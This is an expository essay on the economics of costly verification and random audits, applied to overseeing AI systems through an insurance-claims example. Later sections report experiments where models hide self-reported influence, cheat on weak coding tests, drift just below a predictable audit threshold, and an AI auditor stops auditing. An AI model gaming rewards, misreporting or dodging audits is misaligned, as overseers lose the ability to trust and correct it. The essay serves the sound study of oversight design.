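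Saketos and colleagues analyze a system in which cases queue for expert review. Sending a case to the expert makes later cases wait longer, so the system should compare the expected cost of an error with the review fee plus the expected cost of the added congestion. In one simulation, an error cost 2 units and a review cost 0.25. When the expert could finish every case before the next one arrived, the system sent the expert any answer with less than an 87.5% chance of being right, as Chow's rule prescribes. When the expert finished a waiting case in only one round out of five, the average cut-off was about 27%, so the system kept many answers that were more likely wrong than right. The share of correct answers fell from 99.4% to 77.1%, although neither the model nor the fee had changed.

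### Two contracts in which cost works in opposite directions

So far we have assumed that the system reports honestly without an incentive. When a contract has to make the informed party report truthfully, a higher cost of checking can lead to more checks or fewer.

Townsend gives an insurance example in which higher checking costs lead to fewer checks. A check costs a fraction λ of the insurance payment, and the customer's income is equally likely to take any value in a range. The insurer doesn't mind risk and only has to break even. If checks are free, the customer buys full insurance and the insurer verifies every loss. As λ approaches 1, the range of incomes that the insurer verifies shrinks to nothing, and the customer ends up with no insurance.

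Suppose a customer with logarithmic utility, a standard way of representing dislike of risk, could lose anything from nothing to everything. If the insurer can afford any claim, the best contract verifies about 64% of losses at λ = 0.1, 49% at λ = 0.2 and 21% at λ = 0.5. When checks cost more, the customer accepts a larger deductible. Townsend suggests that this link between cost and the verification region may hold more generally, but doesn't prove it.

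The standard debt contract works in the opposite direction. In the previous section's loan, measured in units of $100,000, returns are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender must receive 0.3 on average after paying for audits. The firm defaults when its return is below the fixed payment *R*, so *R* is both the probability of default and the share of cases the lender audits.

In default, the firm has *R*/2 on average and the lender takes it all, less the audit cost *c*. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *R*, the lender receives *R*. The fixed payment must therefore satisfy

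*R*(*R*/2 − *c*) + (1 − *R*)*R* = 0.3

which simplifies to

(1 − *c*)*R* − *R*²/2 = 0.3

This equation has two solutions, and the firm prefers the smaller payment:

*R* = (1 − *c*) − √((1 − *c*)² − 0.6)

If audits are free, *R* is 0.37, so the lender verifies 37% of cases. At a cost of 0.1, the share rises to 44%, and at 0.2 it reaches 60%. The loan in the previous section, with its $5,000 audit and $40,000 debt, has *c* = 0.05 and *R* = 0.4.

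More expensive audits reduce what the lender collects from defaulting firms, so solvent firms have to pay more. Some firms that could have paid the old fixed amount can't pay the higher one, so they default and the lender has to audit them too. This effect grows as the cost rises. Raising the cost from 0 to 0.01 adds about 0.6 percentage points to the share of cases audited, while raising it from 0.20 to 0.21 adds more than 3 points.

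Raising the payment *R* increases the lender's expected income, (1 − *c*)*R* − *R*²/2, only until *R* = 1 − *c*. The maximum is (1 − *c*)²/2, which is below the 0.3 the lender needs once *c* is above about 0.225. Debt is the best contract when audits are not random, so no other contract without random audits could satisfy the lender either. The share of cases verified rises to 77% as *c* approaches 0.225, then drops to zero because no loan is made.

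Kjenstad and Su (2012), in *Credit Rationing by Loan Size*, show that a general feature of lending with costly checks and similar problems is that, when the costs are high enough, a borrower cannot get the loan it needs at any interest rate. The lender's expected income rises and then falls as the promised payment increases, so offering more interest doesn't help. Williamson, in *Costly Monitoring, Loan Contracts and Equilibrium Credit Rationing*, found that lenders may finance some borrowers and turn away identical ones.

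The two contracts lead to opposite results because they hold different things fixed. Townsend's insurer has to break even, but the customer can buy less insurance, which needs fewer checks. In the debt example, the size of the loan and the lender's required income are fixed, so only the payment *R* can change, and raising it leads to more audits. Both results assume that the party who promised the checks carries them out.

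Review of flagged decisions usually resembles the insurance example, since an overseer can respond to more expensive reviews by ordering fewer of them and accepting more errors. If a regulator fixes the number of errors, the cost of a review doesn't affect the number of reviews unless it becomes so high that the company stops using the system. Under the 25-error limit, the insurance company would need to review 500 of the original system's decisions whether each review cost $10 or $30. More expensive reviews would lead to more reviews only if the overseer recovered their cost through terms that caused more cases to be flagged. A vendor would be in this position if it licensed its system for a fixed fee and accepted less only from customers who let an auditor examine their accounts.

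### Verification costs across the economy

Catalini and colleagues apply the economics of checking to the whole economy. They argue that AI is making work cheap to produce much faster than people can make it cheap to verify. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

wage × feedback delay / experience

The wage is what an expert verifier earns, and the delay is the time before anyone can tell from the result whether the work was good. The delay is milliseconds for some coding errors and years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often judge the outcome without waiting for it.

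Someone verifies a task only if verification costs less than a budget *B*, the most the organisation will pay for safety. The organisation uses the AI whenever it is cheaper than a human worker, even if no one can afford to verify the result. The organisation therefore verifies less when verification costs more, as in Chow's rule and Townsend's insurance example. The debt result has no counterpart here because the organisation does not have to recover a fixed amount through the checks.

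If the same expert checks both, the formula makes a task with a one-year delay cost 365 times as much to verify as one with a one-day delay. Catalini and colleagues justify this by counting the time the verifier remains responsible for an undetected error. That makes sense for an investment partner whose reputation depends on the outcome. It fits the insurance company's reviewers less well, because checking a claim against the policy takes them the same time whether an error would be discovered next week or in five years.

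A firm in the model weighs its spending on verification against the liability it expects from unverified work. The best budget rises with the liability per failure and the amount of AI work, and falls as the AI becomes better aligned with what its users want. Better alignment has the same effect as in the insurance example, where fewer errors made reviews less worthwhile. The effect of volume differs from that example because the model assumes that spending on verification doesn't grow with the number of tasks it covers. This assumption fits a monitoring tool, which can cover many more decisions at little extra cost, better than human review, where every claim costs another $20.

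Liability affects the number of reviews because a firm counts only the harm it has to pay for. If the insurance company had to pay for only $100 of the $200 harm from each error and its customers bore the rest, its threshold would rise from 10% to 20%. It would stop reviewing the original system's decisions, and the full cost of errors and reviews would rise from $15,000 to $20,000 a day. Catalini and colleagues favour strict liability and compulsory insurance because these make firms willing to pay for more verification.

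They also expect automation to make verification more expensive over time. People become expert verifiers by first doing routine work, so if AI takes over that work, fewer people gain the experience. The remaining experts may also become so scarce that their pay rises faster than their working speed. In the insurance example, if the system improves until its error probabilities run from 0 to 15%, while the cost of a review rises from $20 to $30, the company stops reviewing. About 75 errors then get through instead of 25, and the total cost is $15,000, the same as before the system improved.

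Evidence for this prediction is indirect. Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mainly replaces workers instead of assisting them. This fits the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show how well people can check an AI's work or what they charge for it. The later steps could also turn out differently, since Catalini and colleagues propose simulated practice to replace some of the lost experience and better monitoring tools to shorten the wait for feedback.

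## Should unflagged decisions be reviewed at random?

The cost figures in the previous section assume honest scores. The charges and holds described earlier can give the AI a reason to be honest, but they burden every unflagged claim, including the safe ones. An overseer could instead leave most unflagged decisions alone, review a few at random, and impose a heavy penalty whenever a review finds that the AI hid a doubt. Townsend analysed such a scheme in 1979 and found that it can do better than his own threshold rule.

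### Townsend's objection to his own threshold

Suppose a firm's return is equally likely to be $40,000 or $100,000. The firm pays the investor $20,000 if it reports the low return and $45,000 if it reports the high one, and an audit costs the firm $5,000. Under the threshold rule, the investor audits every low report. A firm that earned $100,000 keeps $55,000 if it is honest and nothing if an audit catches it lying, so the threat of an audit is much stronger than it needs to be.

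If the investor audits a low report with probability *q*, a lying firm escapes with probability 1 − *q* and keeps $80,000. A firm that cares only about its average income gains from lying only if (1 − *q*) × $80,000 is more than $55,000, so an audit rate of 31.25% is enough to keep it honest. Average spending on audits falls from $2,500 to about $780, the investor receives the same payments as before, and the firm keeps the savings. A firm that dislikes risk would need even fewer audits, because the payoff from lying is now uncertain.

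Townsend proved that random audits can improve on the best threshold contract for a risk-averse firm with two possible returns. Starting from that contract, the investor can always lower the audit probability slightly without tempting the firm to lie. He wrote that this weakens his results on thresholds, and cited government bank audits as an example of audits with partly random timing.

### How many unflagged claims to audit

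The same reasoning gives a minimum audit rate for AI decisions. Let *G* be what the system gains by hiding a doubtful case, *P* what it loses if a review exposes this, and *q* the probability of a review. Hiding the case is worth *G* − *qP* on average, so honesty is at least as good when

*q* ≥ *G*/*P*

Suppose that leaving a doubtful claim unflagged is worth $5 to the insurance company's vendor, and that the contract charges the vendor $100 for each hidden claim a review exposes. The company then has to audit 5% of unflagged claims. An honest vendor leaves 500 claims a day unflagged, so the company audits 25 of them, at a cost of $500. The audits correct an average of 1.25 errors, worth $250, so the net cost of keeping the vendor honest is $250 a day. The company's total daily cost is $15,250. Without audits or charges, the vendor would flag nothing and the total would be $20,000.

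The company has to promise to audit 5% of unflagged claims, because a fixed quota of 25 audits a day would not deter the vendor from hiding doubtful claims. If the vendor hid all 500 of them, 1,000 claims would be unflagged and 25 audits would cover only 2.5%. The expected penalty would be $2.50 per hidden claim, half of what the vendor gains by hiding it. The company therefore needs the capacity for 50 audits a day, although it will use only half of it if the vendor is honest. It also has to carry out the audits even though they seldom expose a lie, and the models in this section assume that it will.

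The audits should target unflagged claims because the vendor is tempted to leave claims unflagged when they should be flagged. Reviewers still check flagged claims as usual.

The $100 penalty requires a review to show how doubtful the vendor knew a claim to be, but a real reviewer learns only whether the decision was right. The company can penalize errors instead. Suppose it audits 5% of unflagged claims and charges $1,000 for each wrong decision it finds. Leaving a claim with error probability *p* unflagged then costs the vendor an average of 0.05 × *p* × $1,000, or $50*p*. This exceeds the $5 gain exactly when *p* is above 10%, so it is in the vendor's interest to flag the claims that the company wants to review.

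### Rewards for passing an audit

Townsend guessed that the best audit probability would never rise with the reported return, but he did not prove it. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, reached this result for a principal who wants to collect money from someone whose wealth is hidden. In their efficient schemes, people who report more wealth pay more and are less likely to be audited. The schemes generally use random audits, and people who pass an audit get some of their money back.

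Mookherjee and Png (1989) found that random audits and rewards for honesty are optimal in very general circumstances, for insurance claims as well as taxes. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) point out in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that Mookherjee and Png set no upper limit on rewards and rely on people's dislike of risk to keep the rewards moderate, while Border and Sobel impose a limit.

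A reward for passing an audit is useful because a liar cannot collect it. In the running example, the company could withhold $1 for every unflagged claim, which cuts the gain from hiding a doubtful claim from $5 to $4. With a $100 penalty, an audit rate of 4% is then enough. The company would run 20 audits a day instead of 25 and pay the vendor $25 for each one the vendor passes. An honest vendor gives up $500 a day and gets $500 back on average. Returning the dollar on every unflagged claim would cost the company the same amount, but the vendor would also get the dollar back for hidden claims that escape an audit.

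In *Tight Samurai Accountant*, Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025) work out the order in which a principal should use these instruments. At low reported amounts, refunds go only to people who have passed an audit. At higher amounts, the principal also gives refunds without an audit, but only once the refund after an audit has reached its maximum. They call a scheme efficient if no other scheme can collect more from some people, or audit them less, without doing worse elsewhere. Among efficient schemes, audits are all-or-nothing only when the principal's revenue is that of a standard debt contract.

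Insurance policies can reward verified claims less conspicuously. Fagart and Picard studied customers whose dislike of a given risk does not depend on their wealth in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing* (1999). For them, the best policy has a deductible for everyone and an additional deductible for claims the insurer has not checked, so an honest customer is better off after an audit.

### Different audit rates for different reports

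Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, extend the calculation to many agents and many possible reports. One of their examples is a US benefits programme that pays only applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets and can check only a fraction of them. In their model, a report *k* brings a payment pay(*k*). If an audit shows that the report was false, the agent pays a penalty pen(*k*), which is at least as large as the payment. The audit rate that reduces the expected value of falsely reporting *k* to an amount *u* is

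(pay(*k*) − *u*) / pen(*k*)

When *u* is what the agent would get by being honest, this is again the gain from lying divided by the penalty.

Reports that are worth more to the vendor therefore need more frequent audits. Suppose the insurance company pays some unflagged claims immediately, and the vendor gains $8 from each of these, $5 from each other unflagged claim, and nothing from a flagged claim. With a $100 penalty, the company should audit 8% of the immediate payments and 5% of the other unflagged claims. Without random audits, it could not safely treat similar unflagged claims differently.

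Das and colleagues also show which agents lie when audits are too rare. The most profitable lie is worth the same to every agent, whatever their true type. Agents who would get less than this by being honest all tell that lie, or one of several if they are equally profitable, while those who would get more tell the truth. An auditor should therefore expect false reports to come from the agents who would be paid least for honesty, and to be concentrated on a few profitable reports.

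A two-type example shows how abruptly behaviour can change with the audit rate. Half the agents are low types, who receive 1 if they report honestly, and half are high types, who receive 2. An audit costs 1, and a low type it catches claiming to be high pays a penalty of 4. At audit rate *q*, a low type who lies earns 2 − 4*q* on average. This equals the honest payment of 1 when *q* is 25%, so low types gain by lying only below that rate.

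Before payments, the principal gains 3 from an honest low type, 4 from a high type and nothing from a low type that claims to be high. If everyone is honest, the principal's average net gain is (4 − *q*)/2. If all the low types lie, it is *q*, including the penalties collected. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent agents do whatever is worst for the principal.

| Audit rate for high reports | What low types do | Principal's net gain in the worst case |
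|---|---|---|
| 24% | Lie | 0.24 |
| 25% | Are indifferent | 0.25 |
| 26% | Tell the truth | 1.87 |
| 50% | Tell the truth | 1.75 |

There is no exact best rate, because moving closer to 25% from above always saves a little money, but at 25% itself the principal's guaranteed gain falls from almost 1.875 to 0.25. An overseer should therefore stay slightly above the calculated minimum, especially if it has only a rough idea of what the system gains by hiding a case. For the insurance company, raising the rate from 5% to 6% adds five audits and $100 in review fees a day. If the rate were slightly too low, the vendor could stop flagging claims altogether.

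However, audits are not always worth their cost. In a simulation with three types, when most agents belonged to the highest-paid type, the principal did best by letting everyone claim the highest payment. For the insurance company, audits are worth their cost, because they cost a net $250 a day and protect the $5,000 a day that the company saves by reviewing the right claims.

With a fixed audit budget, universal lying is an equilibrium under any audit policy if the number of available audits is at or below a threshold. This threshold is the number of agents times the gap between the two highest payments, divided by the penalty for falsely claiming the highest. If we treat each claim as a separate agent and use the original two options, flagged and unflagged, the insurance company's threshold is 1,000 × $5/$100 = 50 audits, which is the capacity calculated above.

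Das and colleagues also consider adaptive audits, where the principal announces in advance how its audit rates will respond to the overall pattern of reports. They prove that when each audit has a fixed cost, adaptive rules can guarantee the principal no more than fixed rates can. The proof requires that penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments from one report to the next, and that each agent be too small to affect the overall pattern. A single vendor that scores all 1,000 claims violates the second condition. Since a sudden fall in the number of flags is suspicious, the insurance company might therefore still gain by auditing more on days with unusually few flags.

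### Random audits of AI systems

Experiments with language models also show the danger of letting a system's own reports determine what is audited. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to report how strongly each part of an input had influenced their answer. A verifier can test such a report by changing one part at a time and checking whether the answer changes, but it lacks the resources to test every part. A natural rule is to focus on the parts the model reports as important.

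This rule penalizes honest reports because the model loses points for any difference between its report and the test result, and a handful of trials measures influence imprecisely. If changing a part would alter the answer half the time, an honest report loses an average of 0.083 points when the verifier tests that part three times. The model can avoid the test and the loss by reporting no influence. Zhang and colleagues gave five commercial models a single choice with the payoffs stated, and the models switched almost completely between suppression and honesty as the audit rule changed. Reserving a small share of the audits for parts chosen without regard to the report makes honesty better than reporting no influence.

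Models respond less predictably when they receive the penalties during training. According to the formula *G*/*P*, an overseer can halve the number of audits by doubling the penalty. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, using small models trained to score well with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human. Such training teaches models to exploit flaws in the scoring. The researchers audited random answers with a more accurate scorer and penalized those whose original score was inflated. They varied the audit rate but kept the expected penalty (the audit rate times the size of the penalty) constant.

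Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. As the audit rate rose from 2% to 20%, the trained model's win rate in comparisons scored by an independent AI judge rose by about 4 percentage points. Rare severe audits were barely better than none. Audits in this experiment also replaced the flawed score with the more accurate one, so part of the benefit may have come from better feedback rather than deterrence. Still, a model in training learns from the penalties it receives, and it receives very few when audits are rare.

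Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits of answers that one reward model scored much higher than another did. Under this rule, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, a first sign that models can learn to avoid a predictable audit. Random audits have no such threshold, and they were as effective per audit.

In another experiment, random audits did not stop cheating. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a model on programming problems where it could cheat by passing a weak test without solving the problem. When they audited a third of the passing programs at random, cheating still made up 46% to 56% of the model's attempts late in training. With the same penalty and audit fraction, a targeted rule cut cheating to near zero within about ten training steps and used roughly half as many audits.

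The formula helps explain the failure. A program earned 3.5 points for passing, 0.5 for failing and −2.5 if an audit exposed it as a cheat. Cheating instead of failing therefore gained 3 points, and getting caught lost 6, so random audits would have had to cover half the passing programs to deter cheating. The formula is only a rough guide here, because the training algorithm compares 16 attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A cheat gains the most when few of the other attempts pass, and Li and colleagues audited those groups first. Their rule relied on test results rather than the model's reports about itself. An overseer with similar outside evidence of where lying gains the most can concentrate its audits there.

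### A smaller penalty for coming forward

Audits also affect what a system or its vendor does after something has gone wrong. Kaplow and Shavell study people who may commit a harmful act and an authority that can examine only some of them. In their scheme, anyone who admits the act receives a smaller but certain sanction and avoids examination. If this smaller sanction equals the full sanction multiplied by the probability of examination, people have as much reason to avoid the act as before, but the authority has fewer people to examine.

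Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms break a rule, the authority examines 10% of firms at $500 each, and the full fine is $10,000. Without self-reporting, the authority's 100 examinations cost $50,000. If firms can settle by admitting the violation and paying $1,000, all 200 violators have reason to do so, because staying silent also costs them $1,000 on average. The authority then examines 10% of the remaining 800 firms, which costs $40,000. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because a certain payment replaces a gamble. But processing the reports and payments costs money too. If processing costs the same for an admission as for a fine after an examination, the scheme saves money only when that cost is below about $56 per case.

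A flag resembles an admission, since a vendor that flags a doubtful claim gives up $5, which equals the expected penalty from a 5% chance of losing $100. But flags do not save the company any reviews, because it still has to examine the flagged claims to correct errors. An admission that identifies the problem saves more work. If the vendor finds that its system applied an expired policy to 40 claims and says which ones, the company can correct them without searching through thousands. The penalty for a problem the vendor reports should then be well below the penalty for one an auditor finds. Kaplow and Shavell observe that in practice the reduction is often too small to induce people to report.

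Developers have trained models to make similar admissions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work at OpenAI in which a model writes a separate confession after its main answer and is rewarded for the confession's honesty, however the main answer scores. Few cases of misbehaviour went unconfessed. Because honesty is rewarded separately, a confession carries no penalty. This encourages the model to confess honestly, but by Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning it does not discourage the misbehaviour, which would need its own penalty.

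### Limited penalties, honest errors and unequal treatment

If penalties could grow without limit, audits could be made extremely rare. Townsend notes that this would happen in his model if the firm regarded being left with nothing as infinitely bad. Real penalties are limited, for example by a person's wealth or a liability cap in a vendor's contract. If the insurance company could charge its vendor at most $20 for a hidden claim, it would have to audit 25% of unflagged claims, or 125 a day, which would cost $2,500 a day. If the maximum were $5, it would have to audit all of them.

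Training can also cap the penalty that reaches the model. Li and colleagues show that this happens when the algorithm rescales each group's scores by their spread, as many versions do. In a group of 16 attempts, a caught cheat's rescaled score cannot fall below −3.75, however many points the overseer deducts.

Heavy penalties also hurt honest parties when auditors make mistakes. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, examiners sometimes blame people who did nothing wrong. Since everyone who committed the act has reason to admit it, only innocent people pay the full sanction. Errors also weaken deterrence. If examiners wrongly blame 10% of the innocent and wrongly clear 10% of the guilty, the authority has to examine people 25% more often to deter the act as strongly as it would without errors.

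The same thing happens to the insurance company if it charges the vendor $1,000 for each wrong unflagged decision. An honest vendor that flags every claim above 10% still makes errors on the rest and pays an average of $1,250 a day. The company can return this money through a flat fee of $1.25 per claim. The fee doesn't change the incentive to flag, but the vendor can still lose money in a week with unusually many errors. The company could also wait for more evidence before penalizing the vendor. In 500 audited claims, an honest vendor would have about 25 errors, while one that hid every doubtful claim would have about 50.

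A lottery also treats similar cases differently. Two customers may receive the same wrong decision with the same score, but the company corrects only the one it happens to audit. At an audit rate of 5%, about one in twenty customers with unflagged errors gets a correction. The company can reply that every unflagged claim had the same chance of an audit, and that a threshold also treats nearly identical claims differently, such as those with error probabilities of 9.9% and 10.1%.

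People may even prefer some randomness if they share the savings. Scotchmer and Slemrod (1989) found in *Randomness in tax enforcement* that taxpayers can be better off with some uncertainty about their assessed income when the government returns the extra revenue to them. Insurance customers would have a similar reason to accept random audits only if the savings lowered their premiums. Even then, a customer whose wrongly refused claim was not audited would be worse off than one whose identical claim was audited.

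## What happens if the overseer cannot commit to reviewing?

The insurance company's audits of unflagged claims keep its vendor honest, but each audit costs $20 and prevents an average of $10 in errors. If the vendor is honest, the audits never expose a hidden claim. A manager could save money by canceling them as long as the vendor didn't find out, but a vendor that expects this has no reason to flag anything.

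*Engineering & Science* (1986), a Caltech magazine, describes the same difficulty for a tax authority that announces it will audit everyone who reports an income below a cut-off. People below the cut-off report truthfully because they are certain to be audited, so the audits bring in no extra revenue. But if the authority stopped auditing, people with high incomes would start reporting low ones. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) calls such announcements "empty threats" because taxpayers can foresee that the authority will not want to carry them out.

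Only the audits of unflagged claims depend on the company's promise. The company would review flagged claims anyway, because an honest vendor flags claims with an average error probability of 15%, so each $20 review prevents an average loss of $30.

### A game without promises

In an inspection game, one side chooses whether to comply and the other chooses whether to check. Neither can make a binding promise, so each does what is best for it given what it expects from the other. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to two AI models. A "solver" answers questions, and an "auditor" decides which answers to send for a thorough check. The solver gives an honest ("aligned") answer with probability *p*<sub>align</sub>, and the auditor audits with probability *p*<sub>audit</sub>.

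A misaligned answer, such as a plausible guess presented as fact, brings the solver an extra benefit Ω. The solver also receives *r*<sub>A</sub> unless an audit exposes a misaligned answer, in which case it receives the lower amount *r*<sub>M</sub>. Misalignment therefore gains Ω and risks losing the penalty gap *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>. The two balance when

*p*<sub>audit</sub> = Ω / (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>)

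This is the minimum audit rate from the previous section, *G*/*P*, in different notation.

The auditor earns *r*<sub>catch</sub> for exposing a misaligned answer, loses *r*<sub>fp</sub> if it audits an aligned one (a false alarm), and pays *r*<sub>audit</sub> for every audit. Its average gain from an audit is

(1 − *p*<sub>align</sub>) *r*<sub>catch</sub> − *p*<sub>align</sub> *r*<sub>fp</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub>

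which is zero when

*p*<sub>align</sub> = (*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub>) / (*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>)

In equilibrium both equations hold. If the solver always complied, the auditor would stop auditing. The solver would then start to misbehave, the auditor would resume auditing, and the solver would comply again. Both sides must be indifferent between their options for neither to have a reason to change. This assumes that the benefit Ω is smaller than the penalty gap and that catching a misaligned answer earns more than an audit costs.

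The solver's compliance therefore depends only on the auditor's payoffs, and the audit rate depends only on the solver's payoffs. Suppose a catch earns 10, an audit costs 1, false alarms cost nothing, Ω is 1 and the penalty gap is 5. The table shows the equilibrium and the effect of doubling each of three payoffs.

| Payoffs | Compliance | Audit rate | Misaligned answers that escape an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
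| As above | 90% | 20% | 8% of all answers |
| Audit cost doubled to 2 | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Penalty gap doubled to 10 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Catch reward doubled to 20 | 95% | 20% | 4% |

Doubling the penalty gap doesn't improve compliance. It halves the number of audits, so slightly more misaligned answers get through. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this is a known result about inspection games, called the "paradox of penalties". In the laboratory experiments they cite, higher penalties reduced inspection, but people also responded to the penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. Heavier penalties may therefore improve compliance somewhat in practice.

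To raise compliance in this game, the overseer has to make auditing more worthwhile. A reward of 100 for catching a violation would raise compliance to 99%, but no finite reward would raise it to 100%, because the auditor has no reason to audit if compliance is certain.

Honest mistakes can give the auditor a reason to check a compliant solver. In an extended version of the game, Agarwal and colleagues allow a solver that did its best to fail a check. Suppose 15% of a fully compliant solver's answers would fail. At the original payoffs, an audit then earns 1.5 on average and costs 1, so the auditor checks everything and, if the penalty gap is large enough, the solver always complies. If the system improves and only 5% would fail, an audit of a compliant solver earns 0.5 on average, and the auditor again has no reason to check it. The insurance company's error rates are also 15% for flagged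 claims and 5% for unflagged claims, which is why it would willingly review only the flagged ones.

### Two coding models trained together

Agarwal and colleagues also ran this game with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open coding model. For each task, the solver either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor read the program and either abstained or wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail. The researchers trained the models for 80 rounds, updating the solver and then the auditor in each round.

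The study compared two fixed reward schemes with an adaptive one. The simpler fixed scheme used only rewards of 0 and 1, while the default scheme had graded rewards and penalties. In the adaptive scheme, a controller chose one of eight reward tables at the start of each round, favouring tables that had recently produced good results but still trying those it had less data on. It scored results as 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a faulty one that the auditor caught, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an uncaught fault.

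Under the default rewards, the auditor had practically stopped auditing when the researchers examined it partway through training, abstaining 99.7% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the game, in which an auditor loses its incentive to inspect as correct answers become common.

But this can be only part of the explanation, because about 60% of the solver's outputs on held-out tasks were still wrong at the end of training, so the auditor still had many faults to catch. Another possible reason is the reward table. The auditor lost no points for abstaining on a faulty program, but it lost 0.15 points for a test that missed the fault and 2 points for an invalid test, so abstaining was safer for an auditor that often wrote bad tests.

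With adaptive rewards, the share of wrong answers on 200 held-out tasks fell from 0.619 to 0.286. It ended at 0.608 under the simpler fixed rewards, 0.598 under the default rewards and 0.622 for a solver trained alone. The improvement came mostly from the solver learning when to abstain, since the auditor caught fewer faults than before. When the researchers forced the solver to answer every task, it failed 86% of the tasks it would have skipped and 58% of all tasks.

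The benefit carried over less well to new problems. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, the solver trained with adaptive rewards gave wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 84% under the simpler fixed rewards. But it abstained so often that it solved fewer tasks, and it scored below the untrained model on the researchers' own scale. The researchers trained each method only once, so some differences could be due to chance.

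The adaptive scheme also needed a dependable overseer. After every round, the researchers ran the programs against tests known to be correct and used the results to choose the next rewards. An insurance company has no equivalent tests for its claims, so it would have to pay for reviews to find out how well its auditor was doing.

### When the auditor keeps the fine

In the basic game, the auditor gets nothing from the solver's penalty, but a tax authority collects the fines. Graetz and colleagues show that larger fines do raise compliance in that case, because they make audits more profitable.

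Suppose 500 of 1,000 taxpayers have high incomes and owe $10,000 more than the others. The fine for falsely reporting a low income is $10,000, and an audit costs $2,000. Exposing a false report brings in $20,000, so audits break even when one low report in ten is false, which happens when about 56 high-income taxpayers cheat. If taxpayers care only about their average income, the authority has to audit half of the low reports to make high-income taxpayers indifferent between cheating and honesty.

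| Audit cost | Fine | Taxpayers who cheat | Share of low reports audited | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $10,000 | 56 | 50% | 278 |
| $4,000 | $10,000 | 125 | 50% | 313 |
| $2,000 | $20,000 | 36 | 33% | 179 |

More expensive audits lead to more cheating and more audits, because the authority audits the same share of low reports and cheating increases the number of low reports.

Graetz and colleagues also allow for taxpayers who are always honest. Their number does not affect the total amount of cheating unless nearly everyone is honest. If only 50 of the high-income taxpayers would ever cheat, at most 50 of 550 low reports are false. An audit then brings in about $1,818 on average, less than it costs, so the authority audits nobody and all 50 cheat. An overseer whose AI systems are almost all honest similarly has little reason to look for any that are not.

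The insurance company's result also depends on who receives the penalty. If the company collects the $100 for each hidden claim it exposes, auditing a hidden claim is worth $130 on average, including $30 from corrected errors. Auditing a safe claim is worth $10. Audits break even when the vendor hides about 45 of its 500 doubtful claims, and the company's total cost is about $15,450 a day, $200 more than with a binding promise. If the vendor instead loses reputation, the company gains just the $30 from auditing a hidden claim. Audits then break even only when the vendor hides all 500 doubtful claims, and the total cost is $20,000 a day.

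Limited capacity makes the problem worse. *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) found that when the authority can't afford all the audits it wants to make, the usual result is that everyone who can gain by cheating does so. Each false report makes an audit of any other report less likely, as with the fixed quota of audits in the previous section.

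With two income levels, the authority has only one kind of report to audit. Reinganum and Wilde allowed a continuous range of incomes in *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* (1984), which they later published as *Equilibrium Verification and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Compliance* (1986). Their tax authority reads a report before deciding how hard to check it. Its effort falls gradually as reported income rises, with no threshold at which checks suddenly stop. Taxpayers understate their incomes, though those with higher incomes do so by less.

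### Contracts the overseer will want to carry out

Loan contracts can also work without a promise to audit, but only if some borrowers lie. In the previous section's example, an audit rate of 31.25% was enough to stop a firm with a return of $100,000 from reporting $40,000 and keeping $80,000. Crescenzi (2013), in *Essays on Optimal Contracts with Costly State Verification*, analyzes such contracts when the investor cannot commit to auditing.

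The audit rate stays the same if the payments do, because the firm's temptation to lie hasn't changed. But the investor now needs a reason to audit. If the investor pays the $5,000 fee and recovers an extra $80,000 from each liar, one low report in 16 has to be false for auditing to break even. Since the two returns are equally likely, about one in 15 firms with a high return must lie.

The parties can improve on this by writing the contract so that the investor gains more from auditing. Khalil (1997) argues in *Auditing Without Commitment* that a contract without commitment must give the principal a reason to audit as well as the agent a reason to comply. The best such contract leads to more frequent audits than one with commitment. In one of Crescenzi's models, the lender makes a larger loan than it would if it could commit. The size of the loan acts as a commitment device because auditing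 is more worthwhile when more money is at stake.

The insurance company could apply the same principle by auditing only unflagged claims on which an error would cost more than $400. At an average error probability of 5%, each audit would prevent more than $20 in losses on average, so the company would do these audits even if it fully trusted the vendor. The vendor could still safely hide its doubts about smaller claims.

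Without commitment, random audits can also lose their advantage over a simple threshold. In *Optimal Contracts when Enforcement is a Decision Variable*, Krasa and Villamil (2000) study an investor who decides whether to enforce a contract only after seeing what the firm pays. They prove that simple debt is the best contract when commitment is limited, but find that random contracts are best when both sides can commit.

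Villamil explains that debt reveals as little as possible about the firm's return, which leaves the parties less to renegotiate. If a contract set a different payment for every return, the investor could work out from an honest firm's payment exactly what it had earned. Both sides would then gain by skipping the audit and splitting the fee they saved. Under a debt contract, the investor learns from a default only that the return was too low to cover the debt, and so still has a reason to find out how much is left and collect it.

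However, a debt contract does not guarantee an audit after every default. Hvide and Leite, in *Optimal Debt Contracts Under Costly Enforcement*, find that debt is still the best contract when the parties cannot specify the lender's monitoring in advance and the lender may monitor at random. But in their model, lenders are sometimes lenient, and some borrowers default even though they could pay.

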